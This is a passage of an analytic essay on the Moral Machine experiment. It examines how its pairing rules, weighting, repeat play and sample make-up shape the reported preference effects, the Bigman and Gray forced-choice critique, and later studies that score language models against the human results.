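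Awad and colleagues report an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.49 for age. Every age scenario had a younger side and an older side, and the visitor had to spare exactly one. If the probability of sparing the younger side is p, the probability of sparing the older side is 1 − p, and the AMCE is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A value of 0.49 therefore means that visitors spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time. The AMCE for staying on course rather than swerving was only 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%.

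The published figures are averages over people as well as scenarios, so the 0.49 for age is compatible with a majority of visitors not caring about age at all. Visitors would produce that figure if each of them spared the younger side about three times in four, or if 49% always spared the younger side and the other 51% ignored age.

### Who faced whom

In the published data, the gender scenarios always set men against women, and the species scenarios always set humans against pets. Awad and colleagues expect that the effects of species, social value, gender, age and fitness would each halve if they added scenarios with the same type on both sides and gave these equal weight.

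The arithmetic is simple. When two young groups face each other, the visitor spares one and kills the other, so a young group survives half the time whatever the visitor prefers. The same is true of two old groups. With equal weights, the averages become:

- younger groups: (74.5% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 62.25%
- older groups: (25.5% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 37.75%

The difference is 24.5 percentage points, half of the original 49, although nobody's preferences have changed. The effect of number would stay the same, because a larger group can only face a smaller one. The team expects the effects of swerving, riding in the car and crossing legally to grow, presumably because visitors who see similar people on both sides have few other differences on which to base their choice.

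The ranking of the nine dimensions therefore depends partly on the pairing rule. Age had the third-largest effect, but if its effect were about 0.25, it would rank below legality, for which *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) gives human values of 0.3 to 0.4.

Awad and colleagues say that the rule limits their estimates to scenarios with two different groups but does not bias them. They can defend the rule for age by reading "young" as "younger", which requires somebody older on the other side. They concede that they have no such justification for gender or species, since a car could easily face a man in each lane. The team later added a small proportion of same-type scenarios to the site, but left them out of the main results because including them would halve only five of the nine effects and make comparing the effects unfair.

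### Signals and passengers

The site showed scenarios without crossing signals more often than scenarios with either kind of signal, which could distort the estimated effects of other attributes, such as age. Suppose the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age were 0.6 without signals and 0.4 with either kind, and that half of all scenarios had no signals while a quarter had each kind. Averaging over all scenarios would give 0.5, but weighting the three signal options equally would give about 0.47.

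Awad and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of its probability. In the invented example, an observation without signals would count twice and one with a particular signal four times. They also checked that the site had shown the different kinds of scenario in nearly the planned proportions. Equal weights are a convention, and real crossings may not be divided equally.

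Comparing passengers with pedestrians posed another problem, because only pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. Visitors were more willing to sacrifice pedestrians who crossed on red, so a comparison of all pedestrians with all passengers would have mixed the effect of crossing illegally with the effect of being a pedestrian. The team therefore compared the two groups only in scenarios without signals. It measured the effect of legality only in scenarios where one group of pedestrians was crossing legally and another illegally.

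The published figure for social status also uses only part of the data. The team dropped scenarios containing doctors, pregnant women or criminals to get a cleaner contrast between homeless people and executives. Including those scenarios gave a similar result.

### Pictures, phones and the order of scenarios

Because the site hid the text descriptions by default, some visitors may have misread the icons. All nine effects kept their direction whether or not visitors had opened the descriptions, but they were larger among those who had. Awad and colleagues conclude that the published effects may be too small. This is plausible, because a visitor who mistakes an executive for an ordinary man cannot favor executives. But visitors chose whether to open the descriptions, and those who did may have been more careful or held stronger views. Showing the descriptions to a random half of visitors would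 have tested whether the text itself made the effects larger.

On phones, the site showed one outcome at a time, with smaller characters, which made the two outcomes harder to compare. The team found some differences between phone and desktop answers, but none that changed the direction or order of the effects.

The team also calculated the effects separately for each scenario position in a session, from first to thirteenth, and then for outcomes on the left and right of the screen. The estimates were very similar each time, so fatigue and clicking habits seem to have had little influence on the averages.

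### Repeat visits and unfinished sessions

Visitors could play repeatedly and leave at any time. The paper's reporting summary lists 2.86 million completed sessions from 2.3 million respondents, so at least half a million sessions, about a fifth, were repeats. Completed sessions account for about 37.2 million decisions, and the remaining decisions, roughly 6% of the total, came from unfinished sessions.

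Repeat players had more influence on the results than people who played once. They had also seen their results page, and a player who saw there that they had mostly killed old people might choose differently the next time. To check whether repeat play had affected the findings, Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each visitor's first completed session, and again using only sessions followed by the survey. In both cases, the effects had the same direction and order and were similar in size.

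The team also excluded 33,838 responses that took more than 30 minutes. It chose this limit arbitrarily, after collecting the data, but the excluded responses were under 0.1% of the total and other limits made little difference. Visitors withdrew 43,979 completed sessions, or 1.5%.

The team always put the optional survey after the scenarios because they worried that starting with it would bore visitors. This order created a risk that the scenarios would influence the survey answers. Awad and colleagues consider that risk low, but higher for political and religious views than for age or gender. Making thirteen decisions about who should die might affect how religious visitors say they are, but it is unlikely to change the age they report.

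### Who took part

About 70% of survey takers were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Nobody knows the makeup of the visitors who skipped the survey. Awad and colleagues suggest treating the sample as representative of tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars, who are likely to be among the first to use them. The sample may not represent the other people these cars could hit.

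The team tested how much the imbalance mattered in the United States. It divided survey takers into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared the cells with 15 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. It then gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented cells. If a cell held 6% of the census sample but 2% of the Moral Machine's, each respondent in it counted three times. The team dropped 20 cells that had no Moral Machine respondents, which together covered less than 4% of the census data.

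The reweighting changed little, except for the already small preference for pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest effects kept their order. But the method assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine thinks like women of the same age, income and education who do not play it. It cannot correct for whatever drew her to the site. The team would also have had to repeat the exercise for 129 other countries, but did not because the data were hard to get.

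The worldwide figures also depend on where visitors lived. An especially large number lived in the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. The team could have weighted all countries equally, but then Luxembourg would have counted as much as India. Weighting by population would have given countries such as China and India more influence. Awad and colleagues call each option both justifiable and open to criticism, and they left the responses unweighted.

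The comparison included 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, a cutoff based on a rule of thumb. In a country with 101 respondents making the average of 17 decisions each, people would have judged about 260 age scenarios. Even if the answers were independent, the margin of error for the age effect would be about ±0.1, compared with less than ±0.002 for the whole dataset. The grouping method did not give more weight to countries with more respondents, so the least certain estimates counted as much as those for the United States. The team points out that the resulting groups match known cultural regions, which would be unlikely if the differences were mostly noise.

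### No way to treat people equally

Visitors had to choose one of two outcomes and could not ask the car to ignore who the victims were. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) reported three studies and argued that this restriction explains much of the apparent preference for some kinds of people over others.

In the first, they surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population. They asked about one factor at a time. Half the respondents, selected at random, had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

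The third option did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive, so in the second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed it. It now said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted them to favor people who were obeying the law. In the third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred to allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of victims, over one that also considered personal traits.

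Bigman and Gray also asked what would happen if the Moral Machine made visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might show racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and their colleagues published a reply alongside these studies. They agreed that visitors could not state a preference for equality, but said that visitors could still act on one. Someone who thought cars should ignore age could ignore it too and decide by the signals or the number of victims. If everyone had done this, the AMCE for age would have been zero.

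The results for gender support this argument. The Moral Machine's AMCE was about 0.1, so visitors spared the female side only about 55% of the time, far less than the 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's forced choice. Participants in the forced choice could see only gender, so they had to use it, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors always had something else to go on. The results for age are hard to reconcile. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. If 80% of the Moral Machine's visitors had ignored age, the AMCE could have been at most 0.2, even if all the others had always spared the young. The actual AMCE was 0.49. Either the two groups were very different, or many people use age in a particular case but reject it as a rule.

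The team also criticised the wording of the third option, suggesting that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been equally accurate. When the second study used less attractive wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Finally, the team released the slider answers from the optional survey, in which 585,531 users could put a slider in the middle to say that a dimension should not matter. Most still favored humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the middle was the most common position. The only clear mismatch with the scenario results was on status, where users had favored high-status characters in the scenarios but most often chose the middle on the slider. The team accepted that asking directly about status had revealed something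 the scenarios had not.

The slider results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the sliders started at positions set by the user's own forced choices and the middle had no label saying "treat equally". The preferences for sparing humans and larger groups remain well supported after the exchange, but the exchange gives little reason to think that people want cars to consider gender, fitness or status.

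### One accident or a rule for every car

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Jaques (2019) objects to asking what should happen in a single accident at all, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A choice that seems reasonable once may have terrible effects as a rule for every car. Adding an equality option would not answer this objection.

If cars always spared children at the expense of the elderly, children could run around safely in a supermarket parking lot while cars swerved into old people to avoid them. The elderly could no longer go shopping. If cars always swerved onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the street, everyone would be safer walking in the street. A rule against jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for a minor offense. People who think about rules can also consider solutions that the Moral Machine excluded, such as guardrails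 and better sightlines at crossings.

The parking lot example is exaggerated, because a rule for unavoidable accidents would apply only when a car could not stop, which should be rare there. But the main point does not depend on the example. Bigman and Gray asked how people wanted manufacturers to program cars in general, and got much more egalitarian answers than the Moral Machine did, as one would expect if people judge rules differently from single cases.

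In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) respond to the common objection that the scenarios are too simple. They argue that the experiment depends on this simplicity, because a realistic crash has so many details that researchers could not tell which one had influenced an answer, or apply the result to any other crash. They left out options such as slowing down and stopping safely because everyone would have chosen them.

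They accept that such accidents are extremely rare, but give two reasons to study them. First, a single case could badly damage public trust, since even ordinary crashes of driverless cars get enormous coverage. Second, everyday driving involves a less dramatic version of the same choice. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one to the other depending on how much room it leaves each. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both would save 80 lives, and someone has to choose between them.

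This is a better argument for studying the ethics of driverless cars than for the Moral Machine, which collected no answers about risk. Awad and colleagues call their data a starting point for research on such problems and acknowledge that the answers are not enough on their own to guide the programming of cars.

### What later studies inherited

Much recent work tests large language models on Moral Machine scenarios. bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 configurations. Both studies keep the two outcomes and the nine dimensions, and measure how far a model's AMCEs are from the worldwide human ones. In the second study, a model ten times larger was typically about 21% closer to the human AMCEs. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) uses the same nine measures for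 models that play different personas.

Being close to the human figures is not always good. The human AMCEs for gender, fitness and status are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A model that matched people on everything else but ignored these three traits would have a distance of √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.37. It would lose points for doing what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted. (The closest model in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study had a distance of 0.6.)

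The comparison also treats a single respondent and a whole population as equivalent. GPT-4 models had AMCEs above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets, compared with 0.6 for people, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto see such gaps as a sign that the models overemphasize certain principles. But an AMCE of 0.6 could come from a population in which 20% always spare the pets and 80% always spare the humans, and each person in that majority would score 1 individually.

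*SimBench* (2025) uses the answers of the 492,921 survey takers, grouped by country, to test whether models can predict how people respond. It presents each scenario as text with two options. The original visitors saw pictures and could choose whether to open a text description, and those who opened it showed stronger preferences. A model that reads the descriptions correctly may therefore differ from the human data for reasons unrelated to morals.

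Some language-model versions also lost safeguards that the website had. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that an earlier set of scenarios had distributed the attributes unevenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2", so a model that favored one label would appear to have moral preferences. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all the preferences of LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small older model, reversed. The website had avoided this problem by randomly placing the outcomes on the left or right. In their replication, Oh and Demberg had to discard about 20% of the model's answers because those answers did not clearly pick a case. Some were refusals to choose between people's deaths, so the forced choice again removed the respondents who objected to it.

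Studies with human participants have treated the format differently. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* reuses the original pictures and both outcomes, then shows participants a decision supposedly made by an AI, which may not match their own. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) adds an option to treat all lives equally, in response to criticism of forced choices.

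Two studies rely on the country data. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the AMCEs of the 130 countries as a standard for language models that control robots. It notes that Japan had the weakest preference for sparing more people, but its AMCE was still 0.374, which means that Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 69% of the time. A ranking alone could easily suggest that they did not care about numbers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a set of 24 moral weights to each country's answers and then treats the country as a single voter, so visitors who disagreed with their country's majority have no vote of their own.
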